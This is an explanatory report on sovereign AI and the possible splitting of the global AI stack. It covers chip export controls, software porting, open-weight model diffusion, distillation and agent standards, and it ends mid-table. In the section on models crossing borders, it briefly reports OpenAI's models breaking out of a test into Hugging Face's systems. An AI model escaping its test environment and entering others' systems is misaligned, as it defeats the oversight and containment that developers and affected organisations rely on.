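# Sovereign AI and the Fragmentation of the Global AI Ecosystem

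## What would it mean for AI to split along national lines?

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control some or all of what an artificial intelligence (AI) service depends on, from power stations and chips to the AI models. India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates all put public or state-backed money into it, and the United States and China treat their lead in AI as a strategic asset. Some governments fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off, some want an industry of their own, and some want systems that work in their languages and respect their laws. Together these efforts could divide AI into national or regional systems that no longer work with one another. People have feared that the internet would split in the same way, into a "splinternet", and their long debate over whether this was happening produced terms that are useful for discussing AI.

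### The AI stack

A chatbot belongs to the top layer of what engineers and officials call the AI stack, a supply chain in which each layer depends on the ones beneath it. The popular version, from *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (2026) by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, has five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. The table below adds data, which Huang does not treat as a separate layer but governments care about a good deal. The table's right-hand column draws on *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from two research institutes, Brookings in Washington and CEPS in Brussels.

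| Layer | What it supplies | Who holds the strongest positions |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Steady power for computing and cooling | Canada, the EU, the Nordic states and the United States, with the Middle East rising |
| Chips | The processors and memory that do the arithmetic | The United States in design, Taiwan in advanced manufacture, South Korea in memory, the Netherlands and Japan in chipmaking machines |
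| Data centres | Buildings, networks and cloud software that join thousands of chips into one machine | American cloud companies, and Chinese platforms in China |
| Data | The text, images and records from which a model learns | The United States, China and India for scale; the EU, the UK, Canada and Australia for quality and governance |
| Models | The trained system, in practice a very large file of numbers | The United States and China, with the UK, France, South Korea, India and the UAE emerging |
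| Applications | The products that people use | Many countries, with the United States and China largest |

This stack is used for both training and inference. In training, a developer passes enormous amounts of data through many chips and adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output is good. In inference, somebody runs the finished model to answer questions. A country can run inference without training a model itself by downloading one that a foreign company trained and running it at home.

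The lower layers are hard to enter. A few firms dominate advanced chips and the most capable models, and a chip shortage hurts everyone working in the layers above. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the United States controls 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, leaving 10% for everyone else. Tanner and colleagues therefore expect most countries to find their room for independence near the top, in applications adapted to local languages, laws and industries.

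### How much control governments want

Very few governments are trying to own the whole AI stack. Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about critical AI, and distinguish it from complete self-sufficiency. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) argues that a country is sovereign to the extent that it can understand, develop and regulate AI systems. Belli counts eight layers, including education and cybersecurity, and considers self-sufficiency across them impossible for most countries. ORF America's *Global AI* observes that governments in the Global South are building up selected layers and that none has pursued the entire chain.

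A country can lead in a layer of AI and still depend on other countries for it. Tanner and colleagues rank China as a leader in every layer and the United States as a leader in every layer except physical inputs such as minerals. Yet Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, point out that American chip production needs foreign minerals, that China relies on American semiconductor technology, and that the EU relies on American cloud services.

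The resulting arrangements can combine national and foreign control in odd ways. Under a 2024 deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI group with close ties to the state, the UAE owns the buildings and machines while Microsoft runs them and handles compliance. India funds models for its own languages but trains and serves many of them on American chips and clouds. CSET calls such arrangements "partial sovereignty".

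Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture, turned the choice into a small piece of mathematics. A government spends money on four capacities (data, computing, models, and the fit between AI and local norms), and their weighted sum is its sovereignty score, *S*. Separately it picks a level of openness, *O*, from 0 for autarky to 1 for full participation in international networks. It then maximises

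*W* = α*S* + (1 − α) *g* ln(1 + *kO*) − λ*pO*

Here α is the weight the government gives to sovereignty, *g* and *k* set how much openness pays, *p* is the exposure that each step of openness brings, and λ is the government's dislike of that exposure. The logarithm makes each further step of openness worth a little less than the last, while the exposure grows in a straight line. Setting the marginal gain equal to the marginal exposure gives

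*O*\* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*

whenever that number lies between 0 and 1. A government that cares more about sovereignty, or fears exposure more, opens less. It chooses autarky only if the very first step of openness costs more than it brings, that is, if λ*p* is at least (1 − α)*gk*.

Nobody has measured these quantities, and the curves that Singh and Sengupta chose make a middling answer likely from the start. Their model is still useful because it treats *S* and *O* as separate choices. Building a data centre and banning foreign clouds are both called sovereign AI, but a data centre raises a state's own capacity without making it less open, and only the ban divides the global ecosystem. The two do tend to occur together, though, and Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereignty programmes can become a cover for protectionism and for incompatible markets and standards.

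### The splinternet debate

The word "splinternet" describes an internet broken into national or regional networks that no longer fully connect. Fear of such a split grew after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of mass surveillance and many governments began to talk of keeping data and traffic within their borders. The World Economic Forum then asked three specialists to clarify what people meant by fragmentation. One of them, Vinton Cerf, had helped design the internet's core protocols, the shared rules by which machines exchange data.

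Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016), in *Internet Fragmentation*, found that engineers, companies and activists were using one word for different troubles, and they proposed three definitions:

- Technical fragmentation is a condition in the underlying infrastructure that keeps systems from exchanging data packets or from working consistently at every end point. A rival master directory of internet names would be a grave case, since the same address could then lead two users to two different sites.
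- Governmental fragmentation is a policy that constrains or prevents some uses of the internet to create, distribute or access information. Website blocking belongs here, as do laws that require companies to keep data inside the country.
- Commercial fragmentation is a business practice with the same effect, such as geo-blocking, where a company refuses to show a film to users in the wrong country.

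Drake and colleagues give 28 examples, of which twelve are technical, ten governmental and six commercial. The technical cases break up the internet itself, while the others mostly leave the network whole and restrict what people do on it. They also asked whether each case had happened yet, whether it was intentional, how deep it went and whether it was bad. A company firewall, for example, deliberately cuts machines off from the wider internet, and few people object to it.

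Milton Mueller, a political economist of the internet at Georgia Tech, thought the word "fragmentation" was the problem, because it can be used to prove two opposite things. In *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, a summary of a 2017 book, he notes that the internet has always been in pieces, because it is a federation of self-governing networks that each decide whom to connect to and what to let through. It is also in no danger of breaking, because all those networks use the same Internet Protocol, which beat its competitors in the early 1990s. Network effects protect that protocol, because a network is worth more the more people it reaches, and anyone who leaves for an incompatible one loses contact with everyone who stays.

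In Mueller's account, states are really pursuing "alignment", an attempt to make a global network fit their borders. They filter content to suit local law, require data to be stored locally, keep traffic on domestic routes and push buyers towards domestic suppliers. Mueller lists Germany, Brazil, Australia and the United States among the states that do this, along with authoritarian ones. According to Budnitsky's (2017) review, the book concludes that states cannot resist attempting alignment but can never complete it.

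Mueller's critics have mostly objected to his politics. In *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, Hill accepts his factual claim about network effects but rejects his remedy of moving authority over the internet from states to a transnational community of users. Hill argues that states will inevitably have influence because laws and courts are national, and that pushing states out could hand their power to dominant companies.

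Mueller's claim that the internet has not broken has faced a harder test from events than from reviewers. Russia has rehearsed full disconnection, according to Internet Policy Review's *The internet is breaking up*, and Digital Watch's *Policy Network on Internet Fragmentation (PNIF)* records a shutdown in Iran that affected 90 million people. Mueller can still defend the claim because a shutdown does not create a second, incompatible internet, and the old protocols work as before once the government restores the connection. But that distinction matters very little to an Iranian during the shutdown, which counts as severe governmental fragmentation under the 2016 typology. The two accounts largely agree on the facts but disagree about which layer of the internet the word "fragmentation" should apply to.

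### Where the comparison with AI fails

Much of this applies to AI. It also has layers, and one can fragment while the others stay intact. The tools of alignment are the same: local storage rules, favoured domestic suppliers, and laws about permissible content. Most people reach AI services over the internet, so states can block chatbots as they block websites, and companies can geo-block models as they geo-block films. Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, sees the same pattern in AI. *IGP Year in Review 2025* describes techno-nationalism as a global norm but finds the American and Chinese AI ecosystems still deeply interdependent.

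The comparison fails at the point on which Mueller's optimism depends. A network that reaches nobody is useless. A model that reaches nobody abroad works perfectly well. Copy its weights into a data centre in Lyon or Chengdu, cut the cable at the border, and it will go on answering questions exactly as it did the day before. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) makes the general point: communications networks have split at the surface and stayed whole at the base because reach gives them their value, and AI may not follow that rule. (Caixin Global expects chips to divide much more readily than models, which anyone can copy.)

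Economies of scale help hold the global AI ecosystem together, but less strongly than network effects hold the internet together. Tanner and colleagues stress that chips, data centres and research all have large economies of scale, so a country that goes alone pays more and gets less. The economic analysis *AI in a Fragmenting World* likewise finds that fragmentation slows the spread of AI by raising trade costs and restricting flows of technology and data. A country that leaves the Internet Protocol loses most of the value of being online, whereas one that leaves the world AI market gets more expensive and probably worse AI, which a rich or frightened state may accept. An isolated model also becomes outdated without new data, new chips and regular retraining. The closest thing in AI to a true network effect is in software, where developers write for the programming frameworks that other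 developers already use, and those frameworks work far better with some chips than with others.

A second difference is that Drake and colleagues could measure fragmentation against a known starting point, an internet on which any device could exchange packets with any other willing device. AI never had such a starting point. No common protocol ever joined the world's models, and nobody expects two of them to be interchangeable. One can therefore only ask, case by case, whether something that could have been useful across a border has been stopped there.

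### Variety, competition and four tests

That question also distinguishes fragmentation from variety. Drake and colleagues declined to count different cultures and languages as fragmentation, calling them "simply sources of difference". The same applies to AI models. Singapore funded SEA-LION, a family of open models for South-East Asian languages, but anyone in Brazil may use it, so it adds variety without creating a barrier. Competition does not create a barrier either. If a French ministry buys from the French developer Mistral because Mistral made the better offer, its American rivals lose a sale, but a law forbidding the ministry to buy American would shut them out of that market.

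Fragmentation comes in degrees. In November 2025, President Emmanuel Macron of France called for a European preference in public procurement, which would encourage the ministry to choose a European supplier without requiring it to. The best measure of a barrier is often how much it costs to get around. The economist Eli Noam once welcomed the prospect of many different internets because he expected intermediaries to sell connections between them.

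Four tests follow from all this. They can give different results for the same system.

The first is whether components from different countries can work together. An AI service might use a Taiwanese-made chip, a Chinese model and an Indian application. An export ban can prevent that, and so can incompatibility, for example when software written for one maker's chips needs expensive rewriting to run on another's. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls the capacity to connect different systems technical interoperability.

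Another test is whether data and services can cross borders. For data, this depends on the details of the law. Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localisation, which requires a company to store data inside the country but may still let foreigners process it, from full data sovereignty, which puts both the data and the technology that handles it under domestic control. Full sovereignty is stricter and shuts out far more foreign involvement. Services are simpler to check, because the question is only whether a user in one country can open an account with a provider in another and get the same product.

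The test of answers is whether models from different countries respond to the same question in materially different ways. It has a precedent in the engineers' demand that an action on the internet should produce the same result wherever the user is. This test also needs the most care. Two models from the same city can disagree, so a national difference has to exceed the ordinary differences between developers. Even a large difference amounts to fragmentation, rather than variety, only when people cannot consult both models because of the country they are in.

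The last test is whether rules and evaluation results from one country apply to AI systems built in another. Faveri and colleagues define regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between the rules of different countries, for instance when several of them write the same standard into law. For safety, the practical questions are whether a government can make a foreign developer comply with its rules, and whether it will accept another government's examination of a model in place of its own. A system may pass every other test and fail this one. For example, an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, can run on chips from several countries and serve users on every continent, while only one government is able to question its developer and that government shares nothing it learns.

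## Which parts of the AI supply chain are separating, and which stay shared?

Two analyses from 2026 disagree about how far the American and Chinese AI stacks have separated. In June, *The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton et al., 2026) described two "increasingly incompatible" stacks and warned that companies and governments could soon have to pick one. Its seven authors all work for Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice to companies facing this choice and so has some interest in the choice looking urgent.

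In September the economist Alicia García-Herrero, of the Brussels research institute Bruegel and the bank Natixis, argued in Caixin Global that hardware will split in two but models will still cross between the two sides. She reasons that a layer can split if a single actor can control it. A government can count chips and stop them at a port, but it can't do that with files. BCG also expects hardware to split, so the two disagree mainly about whether models will too.

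### Two markets for chips

Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, has restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a November 2023 rule requires exporters to get a licence to send such chips to any company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent, even if the shipment is going to another country, such as Singapore. In January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 and began considering applications case by case, on conditions that include testing by an American third party.

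Lang and colleagues report that Beijing has not given ByteDance, Nvidia's largest Chinese customer, or other big firms permission to deploy the newly available chips, and that it requires state-funded data centres to use only domestic ones. Both governments are restricting the trade, Washington to slow Chinese AI and Beijing to give Chinese chipmakers customers.

The American controls long covered only chips that were shipped, so a Chinese developer could still rent the same chips by the hour in a foreign company's data centre abroad. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), lists such leasing among the main ways Chinese labs have coped with scarcity, along with smuggling and more efficient model designs. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is intended, according to BIS (2026), to stop companies from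 getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster for frontier training. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large Chinese customer's computing across them. Those already serving such customers have 90 days, until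 mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule also affects buyers with no Chinese customers. BIS, citing the risk of diversion, now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American-owned buyers. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in Malaysia can buy without one.

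China's own chips come mainly from Huawei, which designs the Ascend series, and the manufacturer SMIC. Their best production process is 7-nanometre, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has more than eleven times as much capacity in finer processes. Goujon and colleagues estimate that in 2027 China can make the processors for about 1.2 million Ascend chips if few of them work and Huawei reserves most of the capacity for phones. If half of them work and half of the capacity goes to AI, the estimate exceeds 6 million. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's to do the same computing.

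Even the higher figure holds only if there is enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea hold about 85% of that market, and the American company Micron has the rest. The United States bans the sale of this memory to China, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT is still trying to mass-produce it.

Chip factories are much less separate than the chips they make. Foreign companies still supply about three quarters of the chipmaking equipment sold in China, although their sales there have been slipping while those of the five largest Chinese toolmakers grow at 36% a year. The installed machines need foreign spare parts and engineers. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to withhold both, and Goujon and colleagues expect that the machines would then gradually fail. China could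 retaliate by withholding tungsten, molybdenum and magnets, which the foreign toolmakers need. Both governments are looking for ways to exploit this mutual dependence.

Other countries do not really have two hardware stacks to choose from. Huawei reportedly tried to sell small numbers of Ascend chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but according to Goujon and colleagues the efforts failed under the threat of American displeasure. Washington maintains that the chips contain American technology and that using them breaks its export rules. Lang and colleagues think that cheap Chinese models on cheap Chinese chips could appeal to poorer countries. For now, however, Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand in China.

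### From CUDA to another chip family

A lab that changes chips must also change software. Lang and colleagues state that most commercial AI code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, would need rewriting for CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Any processor can multiply a model's weights, which are just numbers, but making a particular chip multiply them fast takes work.

Developers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, in lines that amount to "multiply these two tables, then apply this function". For each operation, the framework calls a kernel, a short program written for one family of chips. Huawei supplies kernels for common operations on its Ascend chips, and a plug-in redirects PyTorch's calls to them, so a plain model may run almost immediately. Kernels that developers wrote by hand to save time and money are harder to move. One example is a kernel for a new way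 of computing attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others. Such a kernel cuts the tables into tiles that just fit the memory on an Nvidia chip. Ascend chips have different memory sizes and divide the arithmetic differently among their units, so an engineer has to plan the tiles again and rewrite the program.

A compiler then turns the program into machine instructions and, where possible, merges several operations into one to reduce slow memory accesses. Engineers have been using and fixing Nvidia's compiler for almost two decades. A younger compiler may handle an unusual operation badly, so that the model runs correctly but at a fraction of the speed, or stops. Some newer languages, such as Triton, let engineers compile one kernel for several kinds of chip. This saves much of the rewriting, but they usually still have to tune the kernel for each chip.

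Once everything runs, the answers come out slightly different. Computers round their results, so the order of an addition matters. In the common 32-bit format, take 100,000,000, add 1 and subtract 100,000,000, and the result is 0, because the 1 vanishes in rounding. Do the subtraction first and the result is 1. Two kinds of chip add up millions of terms in different orders. They may also lack each other's number formats: DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, trained its V3 model largely in an 8-bit format that Huawei's Ascend 910 series does not support, and anyone who runs V3 on those chips has to convert it. When a chatbot answers a question, a small discrepancy might change a word. In training, errors can build up over thousands of steps until the run fails, and engineers must compare the two systems layer by layer to find the cause. (The same discrepancies would trouble an inspector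 trying to confirm what another country's chips had computed.)

Large models also depend on the network between chips. They don't fit on a single chip, so many chips each compute a part and constantly exchange results. Nvidia's communication software suits its own cables and switches, and developers divide models accordingly. Nvidia's GB200 system tightly connects 72 chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 weaker ones. The two systems differ in the best way to divide a model and in the faults that can interrupt a training run lasting weeks.

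Serving a finished model avoids much of this work, since nothing has to stay stable for weeks and a copy needs far fewer chips. The best-known example is DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026. DeepSeek optimised it for inference on Ascend chips but trained it at least partly on Nvidia's, according to Lang and colleagues. Some models are trained on Chinese chips. IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) mentions GLM-Image, an image generator that the Beijing company Zhipu AI trained on domestic chips. Training a frontier language model is a much larger job, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that Chinese developers lacked the computing power to train models on the scale of the largest American ones.

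The software barrier has little to do with nationality. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) points out that moving from Nvidia to AMD or Intel, both also American, requires extensive rewriting of code too. CUDA separates Nvidia's customers from those of other chipmakers, and it separates countries only where a government prevents people from buying the chips they wrote their software for.

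### Why models cross borders that chips cannot

The November 2026 rule that tightened American controls on chips also formally removed an export classification for certain model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS had created the classification in January 2025 as part of a wider rule, which it announced that May it would not enforce.

Open weights would be very hard to control. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Nobody can recall a file once others have copied it, and García-Herrero argues that a government wanting to stop its use would have to police every developer and business in the country. The file is still of little use to a country without advanced chips, because running a model of that size takes a rack of them. Smaller models need much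 less hardware. *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, says Chinese open models are appealing because people can adapt them to local languages and run them without an enormous data centre.

American companies use Chinese models too. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made cheap Chinese models the default for its engineers and nearly halved its spending on AI. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, Hugging Face first tried to use commercial American models to respond, but their safety guardrails blocked its requests. It then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to contain the attack. Goujon and colleagues report both cases.

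Capability also crosses borders through distillation. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model a very large number of questions, records its answers and any visible reasoning, and trains a "student" model to produce the same text. Only text crosses the border, and the developer never holds the teacher's weights, but the student can still learn much of what the teacher does. Distillation saves much of the work of discovering how to solve hard problems, though training the student still takes chips, and the student usually remains somewhat weaker than its teacher.

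The developer of a teacher model can see who is sending it questions, so García-Herrero's claim that distillation leaves almost no trace seems a little too strong. Goujon and colleagues suggest that stricter identity checks on customers would expose industrial-scale distillation. They add that without such checks nobody can tell how much of China's progress depends on American models. A serious crackdown on distillation would show how much, because Chinese models would fall behind if they had relied heavily on American ones.

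Download figures support García-Herrero's point about the reach of open weights. Goujon and colleagues count more than 2 billion downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face in 2025, 41% of the total, compared with about 1.6 billion, or 31%, for American models. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* puts the 2025 shares at 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. The exact shares depend on the models and dates included. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million in March 2026. Fortune (2026), using Hugging Face's data, reports 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's from January to mid-August 2026.

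Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times while another company downloads it once and serves millions of people. Derivatives, which are new models adapted from an existing one, are better evidence that people are building on a model. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the most derivatives by mid-2025. Alibaba put the number at more than 300,000 in August 2026. A model's nationality becomes blurred as others adapt and republish it. Hugging Face (2026) found that developers with no company behind them accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, largely by compressing, adapting and republishing other people's models.

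### National models on foreign foundations

Many models that governments and national champions present as their own are adaptations of this kind. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI started from models by Google and Meta. The Indian company Sarvam, which the government had already chosen to build a national model from scratch, based its Sarvam-M on a model from France's Mistral. The first version of K2 Think, from Abu Dhabi, used Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's SEA-LION has used Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Qwen at different times, moving between American and Chinese models as better ones appeared.

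Researchers disagree about whose models countries mostly build on. In a study published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Meinhardt and colleagues find that most localisation still adapts American open-weight models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes Chinese models as becoming the usual platform for sovereign AI in the 150 partner countries of China's Belt and Road investment programme. Neither source counts how many national models are built on each base model. The download figures support Asia Society's view of the direction of change, but many existing national models were built when Llama was the obvious choice.

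The hardware under these models is much more uniform. Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the products that companies sell as sovereign AI and found that, as of June 2026, Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", its term for ready-made AI data centres, in 25 countries, from Ecuador to Vietnam. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. OpenAI had 18 national partnerships. Smaller suppliers also rely on Nvidia chips. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, uses them for the Australian data centres it offers and the Australian model it plans.

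Sovereign cloud services differ in how far they separate the customer from the American supplier. In the lightest arrangement, an American company runs the service but gives the customer extra controls, such as encryption keys that the company does not hold. In a stronger one, a local company operates the American technology. For example, S3NS in France, which is mostly owned by the defence group Thales, runs on Google's cloud software. This arrangement is meant to keep American courts from demanding the data. The most isolated systems have no connection to the supplier's global network. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that such offerings often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. A French operator can keep data from an American court, but it still needs Google's software and chips from an outside supplier.

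Stanford HAI discloses that it has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, but the main finding does little to promote any of them. In most of these countries, sovereign AI has spread American hardware further and made it more expensive to change suppliers later. This counts against the idea that sovereign AI is splitting the world's hardware into national pieces.

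### Where models could still divide

Access to the most capable models is a weak point in the shared model layer. Using an index that combines more than 50 tests, Goujon and colleagues find that every model to advance the frontier since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models three to fourteen months behind. The leading American models are closed, so users reach them through the developer's own servers. The US government can order the developer to block foreign users, as it did with Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026. García-Herrero's porous border therefore works with a delay, and the rest of the world can count on keeping roughly what the frontier offered some months earlier.

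Even that depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. They earn little from free downloads, and some now require large commercial users to negotiate a paid licence. Goujon and colleagues also think Beijing may become less keen on open release as models become more dangerous. For now, Beijing encourages it. President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI as a "historic opportunity" in July 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, an American research institute.

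BCG's account of incompatible AI stacks fits best within the United States and China. Apple works with Alibaba for its AI features in China and with OpenAI elsewhere, and foreign cloud companies have a negligible share of either market. The account fits models less well, since engineers at Coinbase, a US company, use Chinese models every day. Lang and colleagues concede that open-weight models may still work across both stacks and that companies elsewhere can mix the two at a manageable cost. Their case for incompatibility therefore depends on a forecast that each side will tune its models to its own chips until mixing the stacks becomes expensive.

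DeepSeek's V4 is a first sign of such tuning, but DeepSeek trained it partly on Nvidia chips, so it clearly runs on those too. AI models are also now good at programming, so porting models between chips could get easier even as the chips grow less alike. A leading Chinese model that ran well only on Ascend chips would be strong evidence for BCG's view. For now, BCG advises executives on the assumption that this has not happened. It recommends that they pair a closed American model with an open one they host themselves, and build software that can switch between suppliers without being rewritten.

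## Are technical standards for AI growing apart?

BCG's advice to build software that can switch between suppliers works only if the suppliers' products connect in the same way. Some technical standards for AI specify how products connect. Others set out how a company should manage or test its AI systems. A third kind supplies the technical details of a law. For example, a legislature may require AI-generated images to carry a label, and a standard then sets the label's size and position. Chinese and American companies still largely share the standards for connecting software, but the standards attached to laws are growing apart because the laws differ.

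### One call from an agent to a tool

A language model only produces text. Without tools, it can only list steps for its user to carry out, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains. An agent is a model joined to software that acts on the model's text, for example by searching a database or sending an email. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the American developer Anthropic released in 2024, standardises how agents connect to outside tools.

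Suppose a woman asks an agent whether she is free on Thursday afternoon:

1. The agent's software asks the calendar's MCP server, a small program that controls access to the calendar, what it can do. The server returns a list of tools, each with a name, a description in plain language and the inputs it needs.
2. The software gives the model this list together with the question.
3. The model produces a short piece of structured text that names the calendar-search tool and fills in Thursday's times.
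4. The software checks that the user has allowed this and sends the request to the server in MCP's format.
5. The server searches the calendar and returns two meetings.
6. The software passes them to the model, which writes the answer.

The model doesn't access the calendar directly, and the calendar's server works the same way regardless of who made the model. A company could therefore replace an American model with a Chinese one and keep all its tools. The standard also reduces the number of connectors needed. Connecting ten applications to a hundred tools separately takes 1,000 connectors, but a common protocol takes only 110, one for each application and tool.

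Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects AI agents to one another. For example, an airline's agent might publish a description of what it can do. A customer's AI travel agent, built by another company, could then find it, send it a booking and track the booking's progress.

### Who governs the protocols

Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. Anthropic donated MCP in December to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. By then, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 97 million times a month, according to the project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2025). Eight companies, all American, paid $350,000 each for top-tier membership in the new foundation, which The Stack, a technology news site, says buys "influence over the strategic direction, budget,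 and approval of new technical projects". They are Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Chinese companies use these protocols anyway. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent added MCP to their developer platforms in spring 2025. Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, joined the foundation at its second-highest level in autumn 2026, when membership reached 305, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). Even Huawei, which cannot buy advanced American chips, presented its agent software at a September meeting described in the foundation's *Safety, Messaging & Open Source Agents at AAIF Shanghai Meetup*.

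China is also writing its own standards. In June 2026 it released seven national standards for connecting agents, covering how they identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and use tools, according to Li's *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (2026). *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in November a state research academy and companies including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi signed a pact committing them to common infrastructure and compatibility between their agents.

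The Chinese standards serve much the same purpose as MCP and A2A, but this alone does not prevent the two countries' agents from working together. A converter can translate one message format into another, and a toolmaker can support both. Identity checks are more likely to create a barrier. If Chinese platforms accepted only agents approved by a Chinese registry, they would reject an unapproved foreign agent even if its messages were correctly formatted. Network effects discourage such a split, and in this respect agent protocols are much more like the internet than AI models are.

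### How to manage an AI system

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology called JTC 1. Its subcommittee 42, or SC 42, writes AI standards. National standards bodies, including those of China, the United States and most European countries, send experts to SC 42 and vote on its standards.

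The subcommittee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which describes a management system for AI. A company that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its systems' risks and their effects on people, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the company. The standard does not set how accurate or safe a model must be, so firms in Shenzhen and Texas can hold the same certificate while their models behave very differently. The lack of such requirements makes the standard easy for governments to accept, and China has adopted the text as a recommended national standard, GB/T 45081-2024.

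The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST has also published a "crosswalk", a table that matches parts of the framework to a draft of the EU's AI law and to principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The crosswalk helps companies reuse their paperwork abroad, but it does not oblige foreign regulators to accept that paperwork.

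### How a standard acquires legal force

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and leaves the detail to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once they publish a standard, the European Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the standard then gives a "presumption of conformity", meaning that a company that follows it is presumed to have met the requirements it covers. Other companies must prove compliance another way.

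The standards are very late. Their deadline has moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional fast track, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a public consultation goes well, they skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next edition.

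The first standard, EN 18286, covers a provider's quality management system and became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and other subjects are still to come. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. According to the law firm Cooley, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices. In the amending law, the European Union (2026) cites the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

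Europe wrote its own standard, EN 18286, although it covers some of the same ground as ISO/IEC 42001. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "home-grown" and explains that "quality" here means compliance. An organisation can run its AI in an orderly way and still break the AI Act, so an international certificate could not show compliance with the Act. The separation is only partial, because Europe is developing another standard, 24970, jointly with ISO and IEC.

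China has a simpler arrangement, in which standards prefixed GB/T are recommendations and those prefixed GB are mandatory. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes the mandatory standards as having almost the authority of law and often being more useful than the law to those who must comply. One of them, GB 45438-2025, covers the labelling of AI-generated content, which the EU also regulates.

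### One image, three sets of requirements

A company might offer the same image generator in China and the EU and use C2PA, a provenance standard from an industry coalition that grew out of projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. A C2PA file carries a manifest, a digitally signed record of where the image came from, how people edited it and whether AI was involved.

| | China | EU | C2PA |
|---|---|---|---|
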